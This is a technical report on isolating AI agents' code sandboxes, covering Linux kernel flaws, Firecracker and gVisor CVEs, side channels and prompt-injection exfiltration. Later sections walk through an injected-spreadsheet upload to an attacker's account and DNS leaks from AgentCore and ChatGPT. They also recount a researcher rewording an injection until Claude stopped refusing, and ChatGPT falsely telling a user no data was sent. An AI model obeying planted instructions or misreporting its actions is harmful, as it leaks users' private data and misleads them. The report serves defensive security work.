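Bugcrowd classifies AWS Fargate, a service that runs containers in microVMs, as "not affected", but AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists it among the affected services and schedules patched versions for May 15 and 19. Both can be correct, because separate microVMs protect customers from one another, while a guest kernel with the flaw still lets a program become root inside its own microVM. This explanation is an inference, since AWS does not specify which kernel it was updating.

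Root access in the guest can also help an attacker target the host. Root can send arbitrary commands to the virtual devices, which ordinary programs cannot do, and some attacks on Firecracker's device code, such as CVE-2026-5747, require root in the guest. Copy Fail could give an attacker that access, but it adds nothing on platforms where the agent already runs as root.

An attacker who had already taken over the Firecracker process could in principle use Copy Fail to become root on an unpatched host. Firecracker's system-call filter should prevent this, but the operator should patch the host anyway.

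Snapshots can also make the damage last longer. A restart removes the altered data, but a Firecracker snapshot would preserve it with the rest of the guest's memory. If a platform took a snapshot after an attack, every sandbox restored from it could start with the altered files. This is also an inference from how snapshots work, but it gives operators a reason to prepare shared snapshots only from machines that have never run untrusted code.

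### gVisor

When a script in gVisor tries to open an AF_ALG socket, the Sentry receives the request, so the host's faulty code does not run. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* stated on April 30 that Copy Fail did not affect containers using GKE Sandbox, the gVisor option in Google's Kubernetes service. The flaw did affect both types of ordinary cluster in that service.

The bulletin does not explain this result, but it follows from gVisor's design. gVisor's security model limits the Sentry to widely used functions and leaves out specialized kernel interfaces, so the request should fail. In *copy.fail*, an engineer writing as obormot reached the same conclusion about the host's code. As a second barrier, the Sentry may not create new sockets on the host by default, so even an attacker who had taken it over could not open the interface. Turning on host networking weakens this barrier because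 the Sentry then needs to create host sockets.

Im's second article also lists gVisor as an effective defence. gVisor sandboxes can share files in the host's page cache, but they are safe from one another because their code cannot reach the flaw. The article wrongly gives the lack of a shared host page cache as one of its reasons.

gVisor prevents its own sandboxes from carrying out the attack but does not protect them if another program on an unpatched host carries it out. On a server that runs both gVisor sandboxes and ordinary containers, an attacker in an ordinary container could alter a cached file that a gVisor sandbox also reads, and the Sentry would pass the altered data to the script.

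gVisor also cannot protect against flaws in software that runs before the sandbox starts. In June 2026, Google Cloud reported several flaws in containerd, the program that sets up containers on its servers. containerd processes some of a container's settings on the host before it starts gVisor, and one of the flaws could let an attacker use those settings to run a command on the host. The attacker would need permission to create containers in the cluster, which a script inside a sandbox would not normally have.

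### Dirty Frag

Operators who could not patch immediately could quickly defend against Copy Fail by stopping Linux from loading `algif_aead`, the kernel module with the faulty code. Blocking the module would affect few programs, but eight days after the disclosure it was no longer a sufficient defence.

On May 7, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, two flaws that also let an ordinary program alter cached files. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* explains that these flaws are in the kernel's networking code. Exploiting them does not require the `algif_aead` module, so a host that had blocked it was still vulnerable.

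Each flaw also works on systems where the other can fail. One works on most distributions but requires permission to create a namespace, which Ubuntu sometimes denies. The other doesn't need that permission but depends on a module that Ubuntu loads by default and most distributions leave out. With both, Kim got root on every major distribution tested.

Kim had reported the flaws privately and planned to publish on May 12, but someone else released an exploit for one of them on May 7. Kim then published both at the request of the mailing list that coordinates security fixes among Linux distributions. Operators had to act before their distributions shipped patches. They could block three more modules, but this would disable the AFS network file system and IPsec, which many corporate networks use for encrypted connections. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* described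 a broader measure, which was to stop the kernel from loading more modules until the next restart and turn off the creation of user namespaces.

Fragnesia followed on May 13. According to Rice, the patch for Dirty Frag had made an older flaw exploitable. PinTheft came soon afterwards, in a module that Arch Linux is the only common distribution to include by default. On the day of Copy Fail's disclosure, Bugcrowd had acknowledged that Theori might just have been lucky with its tool in one part of the kernel. That explanation became less likely over the next few weeks, as researchers found several of the later flaws with AI assistance too.

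Google Cloud's bulletins allow a comparison of the first three cases on one Kubernetes service.

| Flaw | Part of the kernel | Ordinary containers | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Encryption interface | Affected | Not affected |
| Dirty Frag | IPsec and RxRPC networking | Affected, except where a default filter or a missing module blocked the attack | Not affected |
| Fragnesia | Networking | Affected on some clusters with Ubuntu | Not affected |

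Three more bulletins from late April and early May, on other Linux kernel flaws, report the same result for gVisor. Google has an interest in the outcome, since it created gVisor and recommends GKE Sandbox in several of these bulletins. But the exploits for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag are public, so any customer could easily expose a false statement by trying them.

The Dirty Frag row also contains evidence in favour of filters. Google's Autopilot clusters apply a system-call filter by default, and before Kim found the flaw, it was already blocking the call that one of the two attacks needs to create a namespace. Blocking a module after a disclosure protects only against the disclosed attack, and has to be done again for each new flaw. gVisor and Firecracker restrict code in advance much more widely, because untrusted code cannot call the host's encryption or networking interfaces at all.

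E2B's statement predates Dirty Frag, so its point about the omitted module does not cover the later flaws. The separate guest kernel still limits the damage, because a program that used Dirty Frag in a microVM would gain root only in that guest and would then have to break out of Firecracker.

The maintainer of AF_ALG, the kernel interface behind Copy Fail, has since accepted a patch marking it as deprecated, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. General-purpose distributions cannot yet turn it off, because a few programs, such as the Wi-Fi service iwd, still use it. A sandbox doesn't need to manage Wi-Fi, so a platform that builds its own guest kernel can leave the interface out today.

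## Flaws in the sandbox itself

Copy Fail was a flaw in Linux, and both Firecracker and gVisor kept sandboxed code from reaching it on the host. This protection depends on the security of their own code. Researchers have found flaws in both, including one that might have let a guest run code on a Firecracker host.

### A memory error in Firecracker's PCI code

On April 7, 2026, AWS disclosed CVE-2026-5747, an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker. An attacker with root privileges in the guest could make the Firecracker process on the host write data outside the memory it had set aside, overwriting whatever was there. This could crash the process, which would stop only the attacker's own microVM. More seriously, it might let the attacker run code on the host.

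The flaw is in the PCI transport, the code that connects a guest to its virtual disk and network card over a PCI bus. It affects versions 1.13.0 through 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. AWS fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Firecracker uses an older transport by default, so operators were exposed only if they started it with the `--enable-pci` option.

Running code on the host required further conditions. AWS gives a custom guest kernel and certain snapshot configurations as examples. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who rate the flaw a potential escape, add that an attacker would still have to use the stray write to take control of the process. Firecracker's build has protections against this, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who succeeded would still be under the jailer's restrictions. GCVE (2026), a public database of security flaws,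 recorded no exploitation as of April 20, and AWS stated that none of its own services were affected.

The 2020 design had no PCI support, and the flaw first appeared in the version that added it. AWS warns that operators who go back to the older transport may get slower disk and network access. But operators who didn't need the extra speed and had left PCI off had nothing to fix, which is a good argument for the short device list that Firecracker began with.

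An earlier flaw was in the vsock device, which is also missing from the 2020 paper's list. GCVE's *GHSA-979p-m9gj-6h5g* (2022) describes it as a buffer overflow from 2019, in versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, that could cause potentially exploitable crashes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that the flaws of 2026 overturned their previous view that Firecracker had no published escape. But their own history lists the vsock flaw as a potential escape too, so 2026 was less of a change than they suggest.

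### What Anthropic's model found

AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting CVE-2026-5747. On the day of the disclosure, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found a very similar flaw in a virtual machine monitor that is written in a memory-safe language and that cloud providers use in production. The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the memory of a host process. The paper did not name the monitor because its developers had not yet patched the flaw.

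The researchers used the same procedure for all the flaws in their report. They put a project and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

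Mythos Preview did not build a working exploit for the monitor. Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw would make it easy to cause a denial of service and that an attacker could conceivably combine it with other flaws. The model's failure is some evidence that the flaw was hard to exploit, because the model was good at this kind of work. It produced 181 working exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, in a test where Anthropic's previous model had produced two. It also combined Linux kernel flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user root access, in under a day and for less than $2,000. But this was one model's attempt in the spring of 2026, and a stronger model or a patient expert might succeed.

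The unnamed monitor was probably Firecracker, though this is an inference. Firecracker is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and the type of flaw and the date both match. Anthropic (2026) also lists CVE-2026-5747 among the flaws its models found, on a disclosure dashboard dated November 2. However, the dashboard does not connect that entry to the April report, which still did not name the project in July. Carlini and colleagues also described their flaw as unpatched, while AWS's bulletin of the same day already listed fixed versions, but they may have written that passage before the fix came out.

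The question can be settled if Anthropic releases the document describing the flaw, because it published a hash of that document in April. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from it or later produce a different file with the same code. Anyone could calculate the released document's hash and compare it with the one from April. The hashes on the dashboard cannot be used to settle the question because Anthropic calculated them with a longer version of the algorithm.

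### How a memory-safe program can have a memory error

Rust normally prevents out-of-bounds writes. A running program stops before accessing an item beyond the end of a list, and the compiler rejects code that could use memory after the program has released it. But Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets programmers work with raw memory addresses. The compiler cannot verify those operations, so programmers must ensure they are correct.

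A virtual machine monitor needs them. In the disk read described earlier, the guest puts a request in a queue in its own memory, and Firecracker has to find that queue, read it and store the result where the guest expects it. The Rust compiler treats the guest's memory as a large block of bytes. The guest controls the contents and can change them at any time, including while Firecracker is reading. Firecracker must turn numbers supplied by the guest into real addresses on the host, and only its own checks can stop a wrong number from causing a write to the wrong place.

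Such a check can be correct and still fail if the guest can change the number afterwards. CVE-2026-5747 was an error of this general type. The PCI code let a guest change a queue's settings after the device was in use, when they should have been locked.

Cloud Hypervisor, which is also written in Rust, had a memory error too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that its developers disclosed in May 2026 that the virtual disk could use memory it had already released. The flaw affected the default configuration, and an attacker could develop it into a full escape, according to the advisory. Rust still helps because it limits such errors to a small part of the code, which reviewers can find by searching for the word `unsafe`, but in a monitor that part includes the code that handles a hostile guest's requests.

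### The jailer

CVE-2026-1386, from January 2026, is a flaw in the jailer, which confines each Firecracker process. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), it let a user overwrite any file on the host under certain circumstances. It affects versions up to 1.13.1 and version 1.14.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1.

This is much less alarming for a sandbox platform than it first appears. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the attacker must be a user on the host itself, with permission to write to the folders the operator has prepared for the jailer. NixOS's *Arbitrary Host File Overwrite via Symlink in Firecracker Jailer* adds that the jailer must be running as root. As it starts, the jailer copies files into one of those folders, and a symbolic link there could redirect the copy elsewhere on the host.

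Andronchik and Lokhmakov count this flaw as an escape because it allows writes to the host's files. That label is misleading for AI-generated code, because a script in a microVM has no account on the host. The script would first have to break out of the microVM, and the flaw can't be used to do that. Someone who already has limited access to the host could use the flaw to gain much more, so the risk is greatest on servers where several people or services have accounts.

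Operators who could not update could protect themselves by restricting the jailer's folder to trusted users. AWS already did this, so its services were not affected. The severity score was 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for CVE-2026-5747.

The jailer adds a second layer of defence, but some of its code runs with more privilege than the Firecracker process it confines. It has to set up namespaces and folders as root before it can drop its privileges, so any bug in that setup code runs with root privileges. This is a reason to keep the jailer small, but without it, an attacker who took over Firecracker would face fewer restrictions.

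### gVisor's published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched several public databases for flaws published between May 20, 2024, and May 20, 2026. They found three in gVisor, none of which allowed an escape. The table compares these flaws with those in the other software the two studied, including libkrun, another virtual machine monitor.

| Software | Published flaws | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | Two leaked information about the host; one gave extra privileges inside the sandbox |
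| Firecracker | 2 | One potential escape; one let a host user overwrite host files |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | One potential escape; one leaked information about the host |
| runc | 4 | All four allowed some form of escape |
| libkrun | 0 | None |

The most severe of the gVisor flaws is CVE-2025-2713, which Akaoma's *CVE-2025-2713 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) dates to March 28, 2025. gVisor handled file permissions incorrectly, so an unprivileged user could open restricted files. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* explains that a process ran with root-like permissions until it first forked (made a copy of itself). The flaw's severity score is 7.8, close to Firecracker's 8.7, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov class it as an escalation inside the sandbox, where it could harm an application that keeps secrets from some of its own users. If a platform already runs each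 agent as root in a separate sandbox, the flaw gives the agent very little additional access.

One of the two leaks, CVE-2024-10026, came from a weak hash and random seeds that were too small. An attacker could work out a machine's local network address and an identifier that stays the same until the machine restarts. This can help the attacker recognise the machine but gives no control over it. The academic researchers Inon Kaplan, Ron Even and Amit Klein found the flaw. They are the only outside academics whom Andronchik and Lokhmakov found credited for any flaw in the table.

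Older entries include a denial-of-service flaw with a score of 4.8. The Sentry counts how many parts of the system are using each mounted file system, and an error in that count could make the Sentry shut down. The attacker needed root privileges and permission to mount volumes, and could kill only the sandbox. Go's memory protections do not prevent logic errors like this one. Another old flaw, in the Sentry's shared-memory code, has a score of 7.5.

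gVisor has one published escape in its history, CVE-2018-16359, from early 2018. The filter on the Sentry's host calls had a gap that allowed it to rename files on the host. Because this filter has to contain an attacker who has taken over the Sentry, a missing rule there can be as serious as a flaw in the Sentry itself.

The published record on escapes is therefore somewhat better for gVisor than for Firecracker. But because the Sentry does the work of a guest kernel, a flaw that gives a program extra privileges inside the sandbox counts as a gVisor flaw. A flaw that does the same inside a microVM, as Copy Fail could, counts as a Linux flaw. Linux had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, most of which would not help an attacker reach a Firecracker host, just as CVE-2025-2713 would not help one reach a gVisor host.

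The severity scores are also less exact than they look. For one of the Cloud Hypervisor flaws, GitHub's advisory gives 7.2 and the official CVE record gives 9.1. The scores differ only because GitHub's is based on an attacker on the same machine and the CVE record's is based on an attacker on the network.

### Side channels

None of these flaws involve side channels, which Firecracker and gVisor both rely largely on the host to protect against. gVisor's developers write that this also applies when gVisor uses virtualization hardware, and advise operators to keep the host's kernel and firmware up to date.

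The best-known attacks exploit speculative execution. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may already have moved data into a cache. An attacker can sometimes work out what that data was by timing later memory accesses. Spectre is a family of such attacks. Many defences against them are in the host kernel and still protect sandboxes. One is retpoline, a way of compiling the kernel so that the processor cannot predict the destination of certain jumps.

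Another flaw, L1 terminal fault (L1TF), can make a virtual machine a weaker sandbox than an ordinary process. When a page table entry is marked absent, the processor should refuse the access. Affected Intel processors briefly used the physical address in that entry anyway and fetched whatever data the core's fastest cache held for it. An ordinary process cannot choose that address, because the host kernel writes its page tables and can fill absent entries with harmless values. But a guest kernel writes its own page tables, so a hostile one can choose the address.

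Two threads that run on the same core share its L1 data cache, so gVisor's developers warn that nothing prevents one virtual machine from using L1TF against another on the core's second thread. Turning off simultaneous multithreading, as Firecracker's setup guide asks, leaves no second thread to attack, and many newer processors do not have the flaw. On older servers, operators who leave multithreading on get less protection from the hardware boundary than its reputation suggests.

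Weissman and colleagues tested Firecracker versions 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 with existing demonstration code for Spectre and for a group of attacks that read leftover data from a processor's internal buffers. They found that Firecracker added little protection against either. One of the buffer attacks worked only when the target programs ran inside a microVM, and the defences that AWS recommended did not stop it. A Spectre variant also worked with the recommended defences in place and multithreading turned off. They concluded that AWS overstated Firecracker's security and gave operators incomplete guidance.

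The results apply to the processors and software the researchers used, and an operator with newer hardware may face different attacks. They show that following the setup guide does not guarantee security. They also weaken the case against gVisor, since every test included a hardware boundary.

Another kind of side channel reveals activity rather than data. Dipta and colleagues, cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, trained a neural network to recognise workloads from changes in the processor's clock frequency. They tried this on Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and two systems that use special hardware to protect programs from the host itself. Like the page-cache attack by Abudraham and colleagues, it depends on resources that neighbouring sandboxes share rather than on an error in the sandbox.

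A model will not write a side-channel attack by mistake, because these attacks take purpose-built code and many careful measurements. The likely attacker is someone who rents a sandbox to spy on other customers. Side channels are a minor concern for a company that runs only its own agents on its own servers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume such a company and leave side channels out of their comparison, so their favourable results for E2B and gVisor do not cover this risk on a shared platform. A platform with many customers can reduce the risk by never running two customers on the same core at the same time. A customer with very sensitive data can ask for a separate server.

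### What a low count of flaws shows

libkrun has the best record in the table, with no published flaws at all. Andronchik and Lokhmakov nevertheless refuse to rank it. A count of zero could mean that the software has no flaws, that nobody has looked for them, or that the developers fixed some without announcing it. They consider the second explanation the most likely. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of Rust, nearly as many as Firecracker's 85,000, so it is hard to believe that it contains no mistakes. But it has no public fuzzing and far fewer followers on GitHub (2,100, compared with 34,200), and they found no academic study of its security.

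Even finding the published flaws takes some effort. Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched OSV, a large public database, for Firecracker, gVisor, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun by name and got no results, although OSV has a record for CVE-2026-1386. A company that checks its software against a single database could therefore conclude that its sandbox has no published flaws. Counts also rise over time because organisations file old flaws late. For example, the number of Linux flaws recorded for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks.

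AI has widened the gap between the number of flaws that someone knows about and the number made public. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the reports before Anthropic sent them. The other 3,225 went straight to the developers and may include false alarms. Of all the findings the firms had reviewed, 94.2% were real. Anthropic had about 30,000 more unreported candidates, because human review takes much longer than the search.

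Most of these findings are still secret. Anthropic names a project only when the disclosure period ends, and until then its public list gives just a hash and a few details. The named findings include one flaw in Firecracker, one in runc and two in the Linux kernel, but none in gVisor. This is not evidence that gVisor is safer, because the list does not show which projects Anthropic's models searched without finding anything. The models may have searched gVisor thoroughly and found nothing, they may have found flaws that are still secret, or they may not have searched it at all.

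The kinds of flaw in a published record are more informative than their number. Of runc's 16 known flaws, 13 allowed an escape, and several of those came from the same difficulty of setting up a container's file systems on a kernel shared with the host. That pattern reflects the design, and more searching is unlikely to reverse it. gVisor's flaws have mostly stayed inside the sandbox or leaked minor details, as expected from its design. Firecracker's record is too short to show a firm pattern, though both of its potential escapes were in device code outside the original list.

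A low count of reported flaws is better evidence of security when people have searched hard and in public. gVisor's developers fuzz the Sentry continuously, so its lack of recent escapes is stronger evidence than libkrun's count of zero. Similarly, a burst of new reports about Firecracker might mean only that researchers have started to look more closely. These counts would be easier to interpret if AI companies named the projects they had searched without finding flaws and disclosed how much effort they had spent.

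How quickly an operator installs fixes is easier to measure, and AI has made it more important. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could write a working exploit without human help from a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. This used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. Once a fix is published, operators therefore have less time to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

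Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc released a fix for each flaw on the day they disclosed it. Products built on this kind of software took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. One of them, arrakis, had last updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025. The version of E2B that customers install on their own servers used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default in May 2026. That version has the fix for the jailer but not the fix for CVE-2026-5747, a flaw that matters if the operator has turned on PCI. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine from outside which version E2B's hosted service was running.

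## Prompt injection inside a sandbox that holds

Installing every fix on the day it appears does not prevent prompt injection. The attacks on Linux, Firecracker and gVisor described so far all depended on software bugs. An attacker who controls a few words in a document that the model reads may not need a bug, because the model writes the harmful code itself and the sandbox lets it run.

### The spreadsheet with one extra sentence

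Suppose the spreadsheet holds sales figures and customers' home addresses, and a supplier filled in part of it. One cell contains text meant for the model. The sandbox can reach a short list of internet services, including a file-storage service the platform uses for ordinary work. The user asks which region grew fastest.

1. The model writes a script that prints the first rows of the table. The output goes back to the model, along with the text in the cell.
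2. The text tells the model to save a copy of the file with the storage service before it continues, and supplies the key to an account there. The model receives the user's request and the cell as text in the same conversation, and it sometimes follows the cell.
3. The model writes a second script, which compares the regions and also uploads the file.
4. The script opens the spreadsheet. The kernel permits this because the platform put the file there for scripts to read.
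5. The script connects to the storage service. The firewall finds the service on its list and lets the connection through.
6. The service checks the key, which is valid, and saves the file in the attacker's account.
7. The model tells the user which region grew fastest, and the answer is correct.

The script never exceeded its permissions, so isolation did not stop it. The logs are little help afterwards because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, they show only a successful, authorized request after such an attack.

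### What Firecracker and gVisor can check

Firecracker handles only disk blocks and network packets. It has no record of which file a block belongs to, and packet contents are usually encrypted.

gVisor's Sentry has more information, including the name of the file that the script opened and the address that the script contacted. But a script that backs up the user's own report to the same service makes the same system calls in the same order.

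The two uploads differ only in who owns the account and whether the user wanted the transfer. The user's intent is in the conversation with the model, which neither Firecracker nor the Sentry receives. Both decide whether a program may perform an operation without information about its purpose. Under gVisor's security model, a sandboxed program may read and write the container's files and make network connections. The security model documentation also warns that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

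### Claude: uploads to an attacker's account

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on the Claude app much like the one above. Anthropic's code execution tool for developers has no internet access, but the version in the app had recently gained it. The default setting allowed access only to package managers and a few other approved addresses, according to Rehberger's report, *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red. The first address on the list was `api.anthropic.com`, through which programs use Anthropic's services, including file storage.

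In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude looked up the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox, and uploaded it to Rehberger's Anthropic account using a key from the document. An attacker could take up to 30 MB per file this way. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, partly because a readable key looked suspicious. Rehberger changed the wording until the attack worked reliably.

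Rehberger reported the problem on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security program. On October 30 it said this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The problem returned in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on files in folders the user selects. Two days after its release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed Cowork uploading a loan document containing partial social security numbers to an attacker's account. The instructions for the upload were in invisible text in a Word file, and Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.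 *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

Anthropic later described the fix. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, now intercepts requests from Cowork's virtual machine to Anthropic's services and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. This is close to what Rehberger had proposed. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. A program that became root there might be able to get around it.

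The same method worked in both cases, even though Anthropic runs the app's code in gVisor and Cowork used a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel.

### AWS and ChatGPT: data in name lookups

Two other cases involve the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as `example.com` into numerical addresses. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver, which may pass the query to the server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that server can see the names being looked up, so a program can hide data in them, and the replies can carry instructions back. If a sandbox blocks ordinary connections but allows lookups of any name, data can still leave in small pieces.

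AWS's Bedrock AgentCore includes a code interpreter that runs each session in a Firecracker microVM. AWS originally advertised the interpreter's Sandbox network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups still reached servers outside AWS. In the security company's demonstration, a malicious spreadsheet led an agent to run code that took commands from outside through these lookups. The researchers could then read any stored data that the interpreter had permission to read, including customer records and keys they had planted for the test.

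BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1, withdrew it later that month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, although it rated the problem 7.5 out of 10. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported the weakness in November. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS blocked the channel on April 15, seven and a half months after the first report.

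AWS said publicly that its services were working as expected and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3, its file-storage service. This explains why Sandbox mode allowed some lookups, but not why it allowed all of them. After the fix, it allowed only the lookups needed for S3.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* found that the interpreter could still read and write S3 buckets (containers for files) belonging to outsiders, if the buckets' owners allowed it. An attacker could exchange commands and data with the sandbox through such a bucket more easily than through DNS. Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intended the interpreter to have access to S3 and cannot predict which buckets a customer needs. AWS now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access", and one of its automated compliance checks, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*,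 does not accept Sandbox mode as a private network setting.

OpenAI had a similar problem in the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 30, 2026) explains that the environment blocked direct connections but allowed DNS lookups. The attacker's instructions came either from a prompt the user had copied from the internet or from the maker of a custom version of ChatGPT.

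In one demonstration, the researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT as a "personal doctor" and gave it a file of laboratory results. Their server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom version sends data to another company, but here it showed no warning. When the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, before the report came out.

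The attacker in this demonstration took the model's conclusion instead of the whole file, so a filter that searches outgoing traffic for copies of uploaded files would miss the theft.

### Turning the network off

The most effective control is to give the sandbox no network access. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says that doing so "eliminates this risk entirely", which is true of data leaving directly from the sandbox if the block also covers DNS. But according to the same page, connectors, which link Claude to other services such as a user's email, can still communicate when the sandbox's network is off. Rehberger also mentions links in a model's replies as a common route for stolen data.

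Coding agents often need network access to install packages, and Anthropic turns it on by default for individual users of the Claude app, including access to package sources. Anthropic's page lists two different defaults for its Team plan, so a company that handles sensitive data should check the setting.

Operators also need to test the block from outside the sandbox, by checking whether traffic reached the receiving server, because results seen from inside can be wrong. In AgentCore, BeyondTrust's first test command appeared to fail from inside, but the lookup had reached the researchers' server. E2B's *Internet access* describes the opposite error, in which a blocked connection may look successful to a program in the sandbox because the firewall has to accept the connection before it can check the destination.

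### Lists of permitted domains

If an agent needs some internet access, its operator can limit it to a list of permitted domains. On many platforms, operators have to set this up themselves. Sandboxes from E2B and from Vercel, a web hosting company that also rents sandboxes, have full internet access by default. Vercel writes that with such a list, compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data" because the firewall blocks all other domains.

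The attack on Cowork shows why this is too strong. The file went to a permitted domain that served both the user's account and the attacker's. Anthropic now recommends treating each domain on a list as permission for everything a program can do there. By that standard, the default list in Rehberger's report permitted a lot, since it included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other domains on the list allowed similar attacks.

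E2B's filter identifies the domain a program is contacting by reading the name the program sends when it opens a web connection. This works only for ordinary web traffic on two standard ports, and traffic on other ports needs rules based on IP addresses. Many websites share servers, for example in a content delivery network, which stores copies of sites around the world. E2B warns that allowing one site on such a network can also allow others.

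Allowing access only to particular accounts, as Anthropic's proxy does, is safer than allowing whole domains. On AWS, Sonrai Security recommends running the interpreter in the customer's own private network and allowing only named storage buckets. E2B lets customers send a sandbox's connections through their own proxy, where they can apply stricter rules. These measures take more work than listing domains, because somebody has to know which accounts and buckets the task needs.

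### Restricting name lookups

Programs in a sandbox restricted to a list of domains still have to look up the permitted names, so E2B automatically allowed access to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS resolver, whenever a customer permitted a domain. A customer who restricted a sandbox to a single website therefore also gave it access to a server that looks up almost any name on the internet.

According to E2B's documentation, the exception covers all traffic to 8.8.8.8, not just DNS; the address does not appear in the customer's list, and adding it to the list of blocked addresses has no effect.

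According to E2B's changelog, a setting introduced around late October 2026 lets customers choose other DNS servers or none.

| Customer's choice | DNS servers that the sandbox can reach | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| No setting | 8.8.8.8 | Programs can look up any public name |
| A list of up to 10 servers | Only those servers | Another public resolver leaves the same gap |
| An empty list | None | The customer must enter the needed names in a file in the sandbox |

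E2B recommends a resolver that the customer runs. This helps only if the customer also limits which names the resolver will look up, since one that forwards every query leaves the same gap. The empty list closes the gap completely. Permitted websites still work, because E2B's firewall reads the name in the request and makes the connection itself.

If a customer changes the network rules of a running sandbox and leaves out the DNS setting, E2B reverts to 8.8.8.8 as the DNS server. A program that changes these rules during a task should therefore send the full configuration each time.

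For complete isolation, AWS recommends its VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a customer's private network. But Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports a test of this mode on April 26, 2026, in which DNS lookups still escaped unless the customer added a DNS firewall. According to AWS's *Network architecture*, that firewall does not stop a program that connects directly to a numerical address, because no lookup takes place. The customer therefore needs ordinary firewall rules as well.

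### Keeping credentials outside

The simplest way to give a script the key it needs for a service is to put the key in the sandbox, but E2B's *Overview* of its system for storing secrets warns that any code in the sandbox can then read it. Several platforms now offer a safer arrangement, in which the script sends its request without the key and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key before forwarding the request. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one version, and Docker has another in which the sandbox holds only a placeholder. Anthropic likewise keeps GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine in cloud sessions of Claude Code.

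This prevents an attacker from stealing a key and using it elsewhere for months. Vercel writes that a compromised agent has "nothing to exfiltrate" under this arrangement, but it can still leak the customers' addresses in the spreadsheet. An injected script can also use the key without seeing it, because the proxy adds the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. If the key permits deleting records, the script can delete them.

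The arrangement alone would not have prevented the attack on Cowork either. Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but the attacker supplied a different key.

E2B's proxy could help in such a case. According to E2B's documentation, when a customer sets a rule for a service, the proxy replaces the matching part of the request, even if the script has filled it in. The proxy would therefore replace an attacker's key with the customer's, and the file would go to the customer's own account. This is an inference from the documentation, and it holds only if the service has a rule and the rule covers the part of the request containing the key.

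The customer also has to choose those services carefully, because they receive the real key. E2B accepts a rule as broad as `*.com`, which would send the key to every matching address the sandbox contacted over HTTPS.

### Narrow permissions

Limiting a credential's permissions reduces the damage an attacker can do with it, but permissions easily become too broad. In AgentCore, for example, each interpreter can have a role that determines what it may do in the customer's AWS account. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket and stored secret in the account, and had full access to one of AWS's database services. Other parts of AgentCore can use the same role, so a developer may give the interpreter permissions that only those parts need.

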